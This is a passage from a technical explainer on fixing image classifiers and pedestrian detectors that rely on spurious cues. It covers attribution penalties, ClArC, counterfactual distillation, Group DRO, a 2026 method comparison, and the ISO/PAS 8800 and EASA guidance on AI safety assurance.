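Asset 23 remained a suspected weakness after matching, which even widened the gap. Asset 9 did not, because its pedestrians mostly seem to appear in difficult circumstances, where the strong assets also do badly. The pedestrians of asset 4 that the algorithm matched to asset 9 had an average IoU of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the rest of asset 4. Gannamaneni and colleagues call all four remaining gaps for asset 9 negligible, but about a third of the gap with asset 8 remains, which is too much to call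 negligible.

The result affects which data to collect. Asset 9 already has about as many training examples as assets 4 and 24, so more examples of it would probably help little. Asset 23 has only half as many as asset 26, the strongest, so more examples of it might help. The study did not include retraining the network to test this.

It also has some limits as a safety test. It measured performance on the training images. It also left out pedestrians whom the network missed entirely, so the gaps reflect only how well the network outlines people it has at least partly found. Matching can also hide a real weakness. If a 3D model were a small child, matching on the number of pixels would compare the child only with adults who look equally small, and the result would not show a problem caused by children's size.

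### Penalising the wrong attributions

If a tester confirms that a network relies on a spurious cue, the simplest correction is to delete the images that contain the cue and retrain the network. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the useful features in those images, and that the original training may have been extremely expensive.

Several methods use explanations to correct the network instead. Right for the Right Reasons, from 2017, adds a penalty to the training objective. In simplified form, the objective is

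L = L_class + λ Σ mᵢRᵢ²,

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, Rᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, and mᵢ is 1 where a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. To lower L, the network has to recognise the cow while giving little attribution to the grass.

Someone must mark the irrelevant pixels, which is impossible when the cue, such as a colour cast, also covers the object. Anders and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a better heatmap doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the cue, since a network can be altered to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing its predictions.

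### Suppressing a concept direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that work on the network's activations. They use images of one class, some with the cue and some without it, to compute a direction v that represents the cue, much as TCAV does for a concept. The images come from a single class because v would otherwise also capture the difference between classes. A newer way to compute v is to subtract the average activations without the cue from those with it, which is less sensitive to noise than training a linear classifier.

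The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step into the network that sets every image's activations a to the same level along v:

h(a) = a − [v · (a − z)] v.

Here v has length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the cue. Suppose a layer has one unit for a watermark and one for fur, with v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 3). An image with activations (5, 2) becomes (1, 2). The watermark unit now has the value 1 for every image, so later layers can't use it, and the fur unit is unchanged.

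The method also removes fur signal if v points partly towards fur. With v = (0.8, 0.6) and z = (1, 2), an image without a watermark and with activations (1, 6) becomes (−0.92, 4.56), so it loses about a quarter of its fur signal. P-ClArC also applies the same step to every class, including any for which the feature is valid evidence.

RR-ClArC, the "right reason" version, retrains the network with a penalty instead:

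L = L_class + λ · S(x)²,

where S(x) is TCAV's measure of how sensitive the class score is to v. In the earlier TCAV example, image A had a sensitivity of 0.46 and image D had 0.02. Their penalties are 0.21 and 0.0004, so training concentrates on images where the cue matters most. Developers can also restrict the penalty to certain classes.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects the training data. A generator edits each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher, usually a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed too.

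Suppose a network has learned that smiling faces carry a bold watermark. To change the network's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator may make the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the new image joins the training set with the label "not smiling". This adds a combination that the data lacked, an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. If the generator had changed the mouth into a smile, CFKD would have discarded the image. Developers then retrain the network on the enlarged dataset.

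The method can work even if the original data contain no exceptions to the correlation, and nobody has to label the images for the cue. It takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because the generator has to make separate images for each change from one class to another.

### Corrections without explanations

Group DRO and last-layer retraining don't use explanations, but they require information about which images contain the cue because they divide the data into groups by class and cue, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.

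Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If a group with 98% of the images has a loss of 0.1 and one with 2% has a loss of 2.0, the average is only 0.14. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to minimise the loss of the worst group, here 2.0, by giving more weight to groups with high loss. This can fail when a large network memorises the few images in a small group, so the method needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights.

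Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network has already learned the right features but that its final layer relies too heavily on the wrong ones. The method retrains only that layer, using the same number of images from every group, so the size of the smallest group limits how much data it can use.

### A comparison with very little data

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these corrections on five image tasks:

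| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Has the ovarian follicle started to grow? | Size of the follicle |

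Follicles has 1,507 images, and its correlation between cue and class occurs naturally. Each of the other datasets has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other lacked it. This left two minority groups, each with eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the cue but almost none of the other did, which left one such group.

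They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and then applied the corrections. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 51.1% of the images in a test set with groups of equal size.

The next table gives the average of the four groups' test accuracies, in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
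|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
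| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and the methods that use explanations generally did better than the other two. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the generated images but could not find out why.

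Bender developed CFKD and the image generator used here with other colleagues, and Delzer co-wrote a later paper on the method, so the comparison is not an independent test of CFKD, which won. The design also favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a second network instead of a human expert, and that network was trained on balanced data that the other methods never saw. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images from the original training set, although its inventors recommend new ones. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so it could learn almost nothing more from them.

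However, the other methods had perfect group labels, which developers rarely have, and the two ClArC methods had far more tuning than CFKD. The results are good evidence that CFKD can work when the data contain very few exceptions, provided the teacher is reliable. They are weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the methods, since the study used one network design and one starting network per dataset.

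### Group labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Even then, automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew which cue to look for, which a developer might not.

The labels were nearly perfect for Squares but poor for small groups in harder datasets. In symmetric Smiling, ten images of people who weren't smiling had a bold watermark. SpRAy's group for them contained 30 images, but only six belonged there. In Camelyon17, SpRAy sometimes picked out images with a black bar instead of those with a different colour cast. The bar happened to occur in only one class, so SpRAy may have found a spurious cue other than the one under study.

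Results were usually worse with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones. RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, where it did worse than no correction. But on symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. The two sets of labels were almost identical there, so better labels can't explain the improvement, which suggests that chance had a large influence on which version of the network was selected.

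### Choosing a model with two validation images

Most of these corrections have settings, such as the layer in which to suppress the cue. Developers try many settings and keep the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation set. If a minority group has only two images in that set, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Suppose a correction works badly under every setting, and the network recognises only 30% of a minority group. If the validation set has just two images from that group, the network still has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 50 settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them scores 100% is about 99%. A longer search therefore makes the developer more likely to choose a setting that scored well by luck.

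Delzer and Bender saw this happen. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, suppressing the cue in the first layer looked best on the validation images, but the sixth layer was best on the test set. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 highest-ranked networks would have done about as well as the best network with true labels, but selecting by validation score did not pick it. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had fewer settings to try, so they were less exposed to this problem.

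CFKD chose its final network by the share of generated images that the teacher accepted as real changes of class. This method of selection needs no group labels, but it depends on the teacher and the generator.

### Acting on a confirmed weakness

Developers who know the cause of a weakness can collect the data needed to correct it. They can also give existing images more weight, as Gannamaneni et al. (2025) note. For the detector at the start of this section, developers should collect night scenes with people in all kinds of clothing.

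If more data doesn't help, perhaps because the camera records too little light, the manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude driving at night. The car must then recognise when it is leaving the ODD, including when it enters a dark tunnel at noon, and hand over control or stop safely. Narrowing the ODD on the basis of the wrong cause, such as pedestrians' dark coats, would not solve the problem, and no manufacturer could exclude pedestrians in dark coats anyway.

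Either remedy must be tested again on images that were not used to find or correct the fault. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate on a slice is below 5%, a tester needs to run the detector on at least 59 independent pedestrians from that slice with no misses (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The two validation images in the comparison are far too few.

### What safety standards ask for

The main specification for AI in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. The first edition appeared in December 2024, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed it as published. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or process, so it concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI parts of a particular vehicle are safe enough.

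ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on data, which covers the safety analysis, requirements, design, verification and validation of datasets. Another clause covers collecting data from vehicles in use, retraining the system and approving it again. The specification also proposes a causal model of why an AI system falls short, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. A confirmed cause would fit into such a safety argument much better than an unexplained weak slice.

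Explanations have a smaller role. ISO's August 2024 draft lists attention and saliency maps in Annex G, among measures for training, next to a heading on verifying which features a model uses. The annex is informative in both the draft and the published edition, which means it only offers guidance. A carmaker can use heatmaps to support its argument, but the annex doesn't require them.

Aviation guidance gives explanations more prominence. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, treats explainability as one of several new concepts for AI, alongside the ODD and learning assurance, which covers how developers build and check a trained model. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA wants the ODD to provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA describes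 AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, so a good average over unspecified conditions would not be enough.

EASA has begun to turn this approach into regulation. In November 2025 it published a non-binding proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, responding to the EU's AI Act, and opened it for comment for three months. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

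Gannamaneni and colleagues cite work that stresses the need for complete, good-quality data and mostly describes that data using operational design domains (ODDs). For railways, they cite a 2023 research paper, not a standard. Their study of matched pedestrians received German government funding through safe.trAIn, a project on AI for driverless trains.
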